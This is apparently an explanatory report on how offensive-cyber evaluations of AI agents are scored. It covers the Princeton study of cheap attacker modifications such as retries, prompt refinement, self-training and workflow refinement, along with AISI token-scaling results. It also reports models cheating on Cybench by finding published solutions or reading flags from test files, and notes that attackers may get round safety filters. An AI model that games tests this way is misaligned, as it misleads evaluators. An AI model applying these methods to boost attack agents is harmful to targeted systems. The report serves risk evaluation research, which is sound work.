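# Measuring the cyber-attack risk of AI agents that attackers can cheaply modify

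## What does a cyber evaluation measure, and why is one score incomplete?

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can attack computers, for example by finding a weakness in a program, using it to gain unauthorised access, or spreading through a network. Companies that build large language models, university groups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests. The results help developers and officials judge how dangerous a model is and what protections it needs.

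A cyber evaluation usually produces one number, such as the share of tasks the system solved, which applies only to the set-up the testers used. An attacker can change that set-up by rewriting the instructions, replacing the surrounding software, letting the system run for longer, trying again after a failure and, with some models, retraining the model itself. Should an evaluation report the result from one set-up, or the range of results an attacker could reach?

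### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs software that runs each command it writes, returns the output and has it write the next one. This software is called a scaffold, or harness, and the model and scaffold together are called an agent. The scaffold supplies the prompt (the written instructions the model starts from) and tools such as a command line. It also keeps notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

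*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a memory and a scaffold, which run in two loops. In the inner loop, the model issues a command, the target responds, and the scaffold adds both to the memory. This repeats until the agent solves the task or reaches its limit on rounds. The outer loop clears the memory and starts a new attempt.

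Testers put limits on both loops. A common one is the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent may use in one attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also mentions limits on turns, time and money. Limits keep tests affordable and comparable, but testers who use them assume that higher limits would not have changed the result much.

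A configuration is all of this together: model version, prompt, scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts. Even the model version is less fixed than it looks. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and later received a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved state of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

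Testers who want to know the most a model can do have to search for a good configuration, a process called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to split a problem up, giving it extra tools or a better scaffold, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved results about as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

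Under-elicitation is the opposite case, where a model scores lower than it could have in a better configuration. It is hard to spot because a failed run can look similar whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is hard to prove a system is unable to do something dangerous, because results are so sensitive to the prompt and the choice of test examples.

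### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and exploit development

The oldest and simplest format is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), which comes from human hacking contests. The organisers hide a string of text where only a successful attack can reach it, and whoever submits the string solves the task. A computer can check the answer, so testers can run hundreds of attempts cheaply. Difficulty varies a lot. InterCode CTF, a widely used set, takes its 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students, while the longest task in AISI's private suite would take an expert about 12 hours. AISI cautions that these self-contained puzzles cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. They also become outdated quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a security firm co-founder's account that the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within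 four weeks.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers count how many steps the agent completes, so the score reflects partial progress. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. But the network is small and undefended, and the agent begins with a foothold inside it.

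AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had never solved it.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an academic range with 15 real web applications and eight company-like networks containing 156 machines. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. When the researchers added more concrete hints to the prompt, such as which pages had a flaw and of what type, the same agent solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Which pair of scores applies depends on who is using the agent. A novice starts with little more than an address, while someone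 who has already scouted the target can write those hints unaided.

Exploit-development benchmarks give an agent a known flaw in real software and test whether it can build a working attack (an exploit) from it. They don't test whether the agent can find the flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, assembled 898 such problems from ordinary programs, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the core of the Linux operating system. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the process of getting from a flaw to full control into 16 stages, so testers can see where an agent gets stuck and not only that it failed. The British and American government institutes jointly used *ExploitBench* in July 2026 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

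The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. *ExploitGym* reports that GPT-5.5 captured the hidden flag on 210 problems, but counts only 120 as successes. In the other 90, the model got in by an unintended path, often through a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit than the assigned one. Excluding these makes sense for comparing agents on equal terms, but an attacker who only wants to get in would count them.

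Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and that it leaves out the complications of real systems. The paper also gives reasons a score may be too low, such as tight budgets and incidental breakdowns that a person could have fixed in a minute. A score therefore can't simply be read as a minimum estimate of the true danger. It may be too high or too low, and readers need to know the test's set-up before they can guess which.

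### From one attempt to twenty

Suppose an agent succeeds at some task on 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will most likely record a failure. An attacker who allows twenty is in a different position. Each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so if the attempts are independent, all twenty fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

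Nothing about the model has changed, and 5% has become 64%.

Researchers call this quantity pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it they run the agent n times, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no success at all. With 12 runs and 3 successes, for instance, pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%. Developers already use the measure in some of their own reports, with 12 attempts for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by Wei and colleagues' count.

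The example assumes that attempts are independent. Its arithmetic works for the success rate on a single task, but it can be badly wrong for an average over many tasks. If an agent always solves the same one task in twenty and never solves the rest, it scores 5% on the benchmark, and it still scores 5% after twenty attempts at every task. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

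Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed than independent ones. If an attacker reads the record of a failed run and adjusts the prompt before the next, the attempts are no longer independent, and Wei and colleagues note that the standard formula then stops applying. Sometimes the attacker cannot try again. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses is a stateful environment, meaning that earlier actions change it and it cannot be reset. By contrast, an attacker who has copied a program to their own machine can keep retrying, using only computing power.

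Retrying also requires a verifier, meaning a way to tell which attempt worked. Attackers usually don't need to build one, because they can see whether they gained access.

### Reading a time horizon

Many recent evaluations express their result as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which it succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs.

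AISI applies the idea to hacking, with a stricter success rate of 80%. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's set-up, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The 16-minute figure means little if any of these conditions is left out.

AISI also acknowledges that its 2.5 million token cap is low and its scaffold is simple. It chose both so that it could compare models over several years under the same conditions. It also needed the cap because, without it, the newest models in that comparison solved too many tasks for a horizon to be calculated. The figure is therefore useful for plotting a trend but is a poor estimate of what somebody with a larger budget could do today, and a reader who sees it in a headline can't know that.

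The measure also has statistical limits. METR (2026) put the error bars on past estimates at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

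### Capability, safeguards and risk

People often confuse capability, safeguards and risk when they discuss these results. Capability is what a model can be made to do. Safeguards determine what a deployed product refuses or blocks. Risk is the prospect of actual harm, which also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how well the target is defended.

*ExploitGym* shows all of them on the same model. With OpenAI's safety filters switched off, under a programme for approved security researchers, GPT-5.5 produced its 120 exploits. With the default filters on, it produced none, and in 88.2% of cases the filter stopped the agent before it had used any tools. Wang and colleagues tried only the default prompt in this test, and an attacker would presumably try to get round the filter.

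The researchers then turned the filters off again and repeated the successful attacks against software with its standard defences enabled, such as shuffling the layout of a program's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where things are. GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21, and Mythos Preview's fell from 157 to 45. Even these lower counts do not estimate harm, because an attacker would still have to choose a victim who runs the vulnerable version, reach the machine, and avoid being caught.

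AISI tested the capability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. It stated that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. The gap between capability and what the public can get is much smaller for an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and retrain it. Users control the software and can leave the filters out.

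### The idea of a risk envelope

Testing one configuration of an agent gives one score, but the modifications that a given attacker could plausibly make within a stated budget give a range of scores. We can call this range a "risk envelope", though the term is not standard. *The "Bubble" of Risk*, by Wei and colleagues at Princeton, similarly describes risk as a bubble whose size depends on how much freedom an adversary has to improve the agent, rather than as a single value. The group's experiments raised an agent's success on one CTF set by more than 40% for under $36 of computing.

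The definition of the envelope has to include the attacker and their budget. Otherwise, its upper limit becomes whatever the best-funded team in the world could achieve, and every capable model looks alike. AISI's elicitation guidance for testers likewise notes that malicious actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and the computing they can afford. The same model would have a different envelope for an amateur with a small budget than for a well-funded criminal group.

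The effect of the computing budget is the easiest part of the range to measure, since a tester can record when each success occurs in a long run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, want evaluators to publish the whole curve of success rate against compute. Its low end indicates what people with few resources could do, and its high end what well-resourced people could do. In an illustration from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold at which stronger protections become necessary. But the curve varies only compute. Changes to prompts, tools, scaffolds and the model itself can each shift it, and their effects may not simply add up.

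Testers can plot a range of capability from laboratory tasks, but that range alone doesn't measure risk. Estimating risk also requires evidence about what real attackers bother to change and how well real targets withstand attacks.

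## What can an attacker change, and what did the first systematic study find?

Early cyber evaluators changed very little about the agents they tested. Wei and colleagues compared seven evaluations from 2023 to 2025. In five, the agent got several attempts at each task, and in two, the testers varied how many rounds it could take. None of the testers rewrote the agent's prompt after a failure, reorganised its scaffold or retrained its model.

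Wei and colleagues tried all of these changes on the same set of tasks and compared them under one small budget. They released the study in May 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The study first defines a threat model, or what an attacker can do. The attacker can modify both the model and its scaffold and has limited computing power, but gets no help from human experts or stronger models. Any improvement therefore has to come from the agent's own attempts.

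### Why hacking suits self-improvement

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is unusually easy to improve at by trial and error because the result of an attempt shows whether it worked. Someone who breaks a cipher, for instance, gets readable text. The attacker can use this signal to choose which runs to train the model on and when to stop retrying. By contrast, someone who asks a model for a persuasive essay has to read every draft to find out which is best.

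Their other argument is that a successful attack can pay for a great deal of extra computing. Wei puts the income from ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's data until they pay) at more than $1 billion a year. Software companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, so honest researchers have a reason to spend on better agents too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that for a skilled criminal limited mainly by human labour, even a low success rate per attempt can be profitable once agents make attempts cheap and numerous. This argument is about incentives and does not show what criminals actually do.

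### Targets that reset and targets that remember

Whether an attacker can use the verifier repeatedly depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or has many identical copies. One example is guessing passwords against a stolen file of scrambled passwords, since the file never changes and nobody is watching. With a stateful target, earlier actions affect how it responds to later ones. Repeated logins can lock an account and may also lead the defender to log more activity, and a clumsy database attack may get the attacker's address blocked.

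The study treats a stateful target as one that allows a single attempt, during which the agent can't undo a bad step.

A second distinction is when the attacker uses computing power. Deployment-time computing is used during the attack itself, for example to run the agent again on the same target. Adaptation-time computing is used to improve the agent beforehand, and the improvement may carry over to many targets. If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to make most of the improvements in advance. Wei and colleagues imagine an attacker who gathers information about a system, then builds a copy to practise on.

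### The five modifications

Three of the modifications use computing power at deployment time. The simplest is repeated sampling, in which the attacker runs the agent again from the start. The attacker can also raise the limit on rounds within each run. In the third, iterative prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its latest failure and writes advice for the next attempt. The scaffold adds this advice to the task instructions. This takes one extra model call per attempt.

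The other two use adaptation-time computing. In self-training, the attacker runs the agent on practice tasks, then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a small set of records from successful runs. Iterative workflow refinement changes the scaffold instead of the model. A second agent, built on the same model, proposes a new way of organising the work, such as when to plan and when to call a tool. It then receives that version's score on the practice tasks and proposes another.

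Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded outside help because, if an expert supplies hints or a stronger model writes the training examples, it becomes unclear how much of the resulting danger comes from the model under test. This matters to a developer assessing what releasing the model would add to existing risks, and to a court deciding what caused a harm. The restriction also makes the results relevant to attackers who know little about hacking, because the agent corrects itself, though they would still need some machine-learning skill, at least for the self-training.

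### How the experiment worked

The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. They put it in a scaffold that a group at New York University (NYU) had built for CTF tasks, and removed the tool that let the agent give up. By default the agent had 20 rounds per attempt, and the researchers ran it 12 times on each task.

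The tasks came from three benchmarks: InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench. NYU CTF has 200 challenges from the university's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other contests. The researchers tested repeated attempts and longer runs on all three benchmarks, but they compared the full set of modifications only on InterCode, the easiest.

The researchers dropped 10 of InterCode's 100 tasks as unsolvable. Seven needed servers that no longer worked, two depended on images that a text-only model could not read, and one lacked files. They split the remaining 90 into 54 practice tasks and 36 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. They measured difficulty by running the unmodified agent ten times on every task and counting how often it succeeded.

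The study compared modifications with computing capped at 8 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Renting the chip for that long cost less than $36 at Amazon's prices.

### What each modification added

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks in a single attempt. The best modification raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to about 81% (58% × 1.4), a gain of about 23 percentage points.

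The 0.58 figure is for one attempt and the 0.81 is for many, so most of the gain comes from repeated attempts. The failure counts in the paper's appendix show this more clearly.

| Change to the agent | When the attacker spends the computing | Possible with one attempt at the target? | Average tasks failed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt, 20 rounds) | – | Yes | 16.2 in one count, 15.1 in another |
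| 30 rounds instead of 20 | During the attack | Yes | 15.1 |
| Ten plain attempts | During the attack | No | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts with refined prompts | During the attack | No | 6.7 |
| Self-training, 5 passes over the data | Before the attack | Yes | 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement, 2 iterations | Before the attack | Yes | 13.2 |

Wei and colleagues counted the unmodified agent's failures in two ways and got results about one task apart, presumably because they averaged different sets of runs. A change that moves the total by less than one task is therefore hard to tell from noise. The lower count matches the 0.58 baseline.

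Plain retries cut the failures by more than half, but with quickly diminishing returns. The second attempt rescued 3.6 tasks on average and the tenth rescued 0.3. Wei and colleagues describe this flattening with a formula from earlier work on repeated sampling, which can be written as

pass@k ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the agent and the tasks. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate creeps towards 1. Setting a to 0.54 and b to 0.4 reproduces the InterCode results well: 0.58 with one attempt, 0.75 with five and 0.81 with ten.

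Longer runs helped less. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 20 cut the average failures on InterCode from 18.7 to 16.2, and raising it to 30 cut them to 15.1. Fewer runs ended because the agent hit the limit, but more ended because its output was no longer in a format the scaffold could read, or because the record of the run no longer fit in the model's context window. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent got stuck and repeated the same output from round 5 until the end.

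On the harder benchmarks, extra rounds made almost no difference to a single attempt. The agent failed 38.0 of the 40 Cybench tasks with 10 rounds and 37.5 with 30.

Prompt refinement beat plain retries, and Wei and colleagues rank it as the most dangerous of the five modifications, but its lead is small. The largest gap came at five attempts, with 8.0 tasks still unsolved against 8.9 for plain retries. By the tenth attempt, the gap was 0.3 of a task. Refined attempts also used more compute, so 8 GPU-hours allowed at most 15 of them, against 33 plain ones. Wei and colleagues still found refinement ahead when both methods used equal compute. They also conclude that pass@k from independent retries can understate what an attacker gains by learning from each failure, and this general point matters more than the ranking.

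The evidence on self-training is mixed. The researchers ran the agent once through the practice tasks, collected 33 successful runs and fine-tuned the model on them. They report that after five passes over these runs, the model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts they tried. But in the appendix, the same model fails 16.8 tasks per run, slightly more than the unmodified agent. The paper does not reconcile the two results, so it gives only weak support for the claim that 33 examples are enough to improve the agent.

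Longer training had a clearer drawback. After ten passes, the model did better than the less-trained version on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but worse when it had many attempts, because its answers had become too alike. Retrying helps only if the agent does something different. The number of runs in which it repeated one command until time ran out doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8. An attacker who trains an agent to succeed more often on its first attempt can therefore lose some of the benefit of retrying.

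A later experiment suggests that training can change which tasks a model solves without changing how many. *unix-ctf* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and tested the resulting models on InterCode's 100 tasks. The original model solved 23. A version trained on examples and then with reinforcement learning also solved 23, but it lost some general-skills puzzles and gained some in forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A version trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 32.

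Workflow refinement gave the best result for a single attempt. Two iterations reduced the average number of failures from 16.2 to 13.2. The new workflow eliminated formatting errors and made the agent less likely to repeat itself, though more runs ended at the round limit. Seven more iterations didn't improve the result further. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, since the agent proposing new workflows saw only a noisy overall score for each one and so had little information about what had gone wrong.

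### When the attacker has only one attempt

The ranking changes in a stateful environment because the two most effective modifications, plain retries and prompt refinement, require a new start after a failure and are no longer available. The attacker can still use longer runs, self-training and workflow refinement, but has to carry out the last two before the attack begins.

A budget of 8 GPU-hours allows little preparation. Self-training took 7.1 GPU-hours, including the practice runs and the final test. Each iteration of workflow refinement took about 2 GPU-hours, plus 1.3 for the final test, so the budget covered three iterations. Longer runs used less compute, reaching 2.5 GPU-hours at 40 rounds, where they stopped helping. Based on the failure counts, two iterations of workflow refinement raised the share of tasks solved from 55% to 63%, a much smaller gain than an attacker got from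 retries.

An attacker with $36 gains a lot against a program they can copy but much less against a login page that locks them out, so Wei and colleagues want the two kinds of target assessed separately. A larger budget might narrow the gap, since preparation costs a lot up front but the attacker can reuse the result.

However, the study only approximated a stateful target. *InterCode* (2023) runs its tasks inside isolated, disposable virtual containers because some of the commands an agent needs could permanently damage a real system. None of the test tasks therefore locked an account or blocked an address. The researchers counted only the first attempt, so their one-shot scores measure how agents perform when attempts are scarce, but not when a target reacts.

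The newer *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested targets that do react. It put AI defenders into simulated networks, where they could strengthen machines and respond to intrusions while an AI attacker was at work. The attacker's success rate ranged from 41% to 100% across the networks without defenders, and from 0% to 55% with them. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the share of flags captured from 100% to zero. On a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed and nearly halved the number of machines the attacker took over, but did not stop it. Several of the researchers work for a security company whose model was one of the defenders. Even so, the results suggest that a single attempt against an undefended exercise overstates an agent's chances against an actively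 defended network.

### Where the estimate is probably too high

The test tasks were easy. The agent that solved 58% of these school-level tasks in one attempt solved only about 6% of Cybench. A score of 0.81 on InterCode is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against real systems. It is less clear how the relative gain would change on harder tasks. An agent that starts near zero could double its score by solving a few more tasks, or it could keep failing the same tasks however often it tries.

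The practice and test tasks also came from the same contest. This favours self-training and workflow refinement, because what the agent learns in practice is likely to help in the test. A real attacker who builds a copy of a target to practise on may get important details wrong.

Another favourable condition was the perfect verifier. In InterCode, the agent learns at once whether a flag is correct, and a wrong answer only uses up a round. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied imperfect verifiers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. (Stroebl is also one of the two lead authors of the Princeton hacking study.) They had models write short programs, retrying until one passed a basic set of tests, and then checked the accepted programs against a much more thorough set. Some were wrong, and weaker models produced more of these false successes.

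More retries can't fix errors that the tests miss. If only 70% of the programs that pass the basic tests are correct, someone who keeps retrying until a program passes will end up with a correct one 70% of the time, however many attempts they make. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will stay ahead. When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each false success, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten.

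How much of this carries over to hacking depends on the task. An attacker who gains control of a machine usually knows it, as Wei and colleagues argue. But an agent searching for unknown flaws may report some that don't exist, and a defender can set up a decoy machine that makes an attack look successful. Retries help less in those cases than on a CTF.

Even a flag is an imperfect measure of skill. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and checked the record of every run for cheating. When the prompt didn't forbid it, models cheated in 78 of the 210 successful runs, mostly by searching the web for published solutions or looking for the flag in the testing system's own files. Wei and colleagues gave their agent no web-browsing tool, so it had fewer ways to cheat. But the InterCode tasks had been public since 2023, and the model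 may have seen some solutions in training.

### Where it is probably too low

Wei and colleagues chose only 8 GPU-hours to show how much an attacker could do with very little compute. Success rates can keep rising well beyond so small a limit, as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found for spending on Cybench.

They also kept the methods simple, and they list several things that a real attacker could add, including web browsing, reinforcement learning and a person who reads the failed runs and rewrites the prompt. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, published five months before the Princeton study, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of InterCode using a differently built agent with better prompts, more tools and multiple attempts. Earlier groups had reported 29% and 72%. An attacker could therefore score higher on these tasks than 0.81, which one mid-sized model reached by improving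 itself on $36.

Newer models score much higher. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured 40% on Cybench for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later open-weight model, and 49.5% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The set-ups differ, so the comparison with the 6% in the Princeton study is rough, but the gap is too large to come from the set-up alone. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Anthropic reported 93% in a single attempt for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that may be cheating, because Kouremetis and colleagues found that the same model passed 20 of their 23 tasks but solved only 15 cleanly.

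### How much weight the numbers can bear

The small test set could push the estimate in either direction, since each of the 36 tasks is worth nearly 3 percentage points. Wei and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the runs within each task but not the tasks themselves, so the intervals show only how much the score would vary if they ran the same 36 tasks again. For a score near 0.58, the added uncertainty from using 36 different tasks from the same contest could be as large as 16 points either way.

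Comparisons between modifications are somewhat more reliable, since every version of the agent faced the same tasks. The benefit of retrying is far too large to be an accident of the test set, but the choice of tasks could explain both the advantage of refined prompts over plain retries after ten attempts and the ranking of self-training.

The scores and the 40% improvement are now mainly of historical interest. An agent that already solves 95% of a benchmark can't improve on it by 40%. The threat model is more useful today because it doesn't depend on Qwen or on school exercises. Anyone testing a new agent can still ask what the attacker can change, whether the target allows another attempt, and how much computing the attacker can use before and during the attack.

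## How much do longer runs and more attempts add?

Longer runs helped the agent in the Princeton study only a little, while starting again after a failure helped far more. Tests of newer models, mostly by AISI, have since found that run length matters a great deal.

### Runs of 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published a joint study of what happens when evaluators raise their limits. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can't hold 50 million tokens in its context window, so both used compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary as the run goes on.

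Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but their gains leveled off at smaller budgets.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

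success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens).

In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The first 5.4 points take an extra 2 million tokens, while the next 5.4 after the 50 million mark would take another 50 million. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, since no success rate can pass 100%.

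AISI warns that its samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rate precisely at each budget. It also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so the model matters. But an attacker whose scaffold lacks compaction probably wouldn't benefit as much from a larger budget.

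### A simulated company network

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested larger budgets on attacks with many linked steps. It compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step network attack in which the agent has to work across about 20 machines to steal data from a protected database. The other simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

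Progress again increased with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The person running the agent needs no particular skill to get this gain.

The 59% seems to be a relative increase for Claude Opus 4.6. That model averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and 9.8 × 1.59 is 15.6. AISI later reported that the model averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. If so, ten times the tokens added about six steps. For comparison, 18 months of new models raised the average at 10 million tokens by about eight steps, from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps and never completed more than 3.

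There is less data above 10 million tokens than "seven models" suggests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) lists the number of runs behind each curve on The Last Ones. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped at 10 million tokens, and three other models had 15 runs up to that point but only 5 beyond it.

The same evaluation reported the first complete attack on the range. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and was still making progress at 100 million tokens. With only 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so chance alone could explain why the newer checkpoint succeeded 6 times.

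### Where extra compute did little

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, checked whether the pattern holds outside hacking. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. They raised the token limit, compacted the record and let the agent submit up to 999 answers in one run. A separate model ended the run if the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. For hacking, they reused AISI's data from 71 CTF tasks and The Last Ones.

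The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that evaluators typically use to the study's own limit. To make these gains comparable, the last column divides each one by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

| Benchmark | Subject | Token budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
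| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a larger budget would add little on either software benchmark (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro). For TerminalBench this is misleading, because they raised the budget by only 37%. Relative to that increase, its score rose faster than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is also unreliable, because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

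AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the starting point explains the difference, since most of the gain comes at budgets that evaluators of those benchmarks already allow.

Larger budgets hardly changed HealthBench scores. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, hacking should be among the areas that benefit most. The reused data fit this, since all ten models with CTF results were still improving at 50 million tokens.

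However, the test for "still improving" is lenient. A curve passes if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is at least 1 point per tenfold increase. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, a model passes if just two of its 355 runs succeed after the 25 million mark. On The Last Ones, two of the five models failed even this test, so the claim that there is no plateau doesn't hold for every model. Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low level, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top.

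Newer models get more out of a large budget, mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues compared models from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026) on the CTF tasks. Using a regression, they estimate that the newest model is about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a task of average difficulty in at least two of five runs, and that it needs only about a quarter as many output tokens for such a task. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

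### How much depends on feedback?

In AISI's hacking runs, the agent always learned whether it had succeeded, but not how close it had come. McFadyen and colleagues had no hacking runs without this feedback, so they left hacking out of their comparison of runs with and without it. On the other five benchmarks, they ran each task five times with feedback on every answer and five times without.

Telling the agent which answers were wrong made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing more submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. TerminalBench is a closer match to hacking, because the agent works through a command line and can see what its commands do. There the gains were 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without, and the effect of feedback on eventual success was not statistically significant. Feedback mainly reduced the number of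 submissions needed, with agents that had it getting 90% of the gain within 5 submissions and the others needing 14.

Even the runs without feedback were scored generously. A run counted as a success if any submitted answer was right, so an agent could replace a correct answer with a wrong one and still get credit. Scoring only the first or the last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

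AISI's set-up is fairly realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. If TerminalBench is a good guide, most of the gain from longer runs would remain even without an outside signal of success, though the AISI data can't show whether this holds for hacking.

### One long run or several shorter ones

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can use them serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. A long run lets the agent build on what it has learned, while starting a new run frees it from an early mistake.

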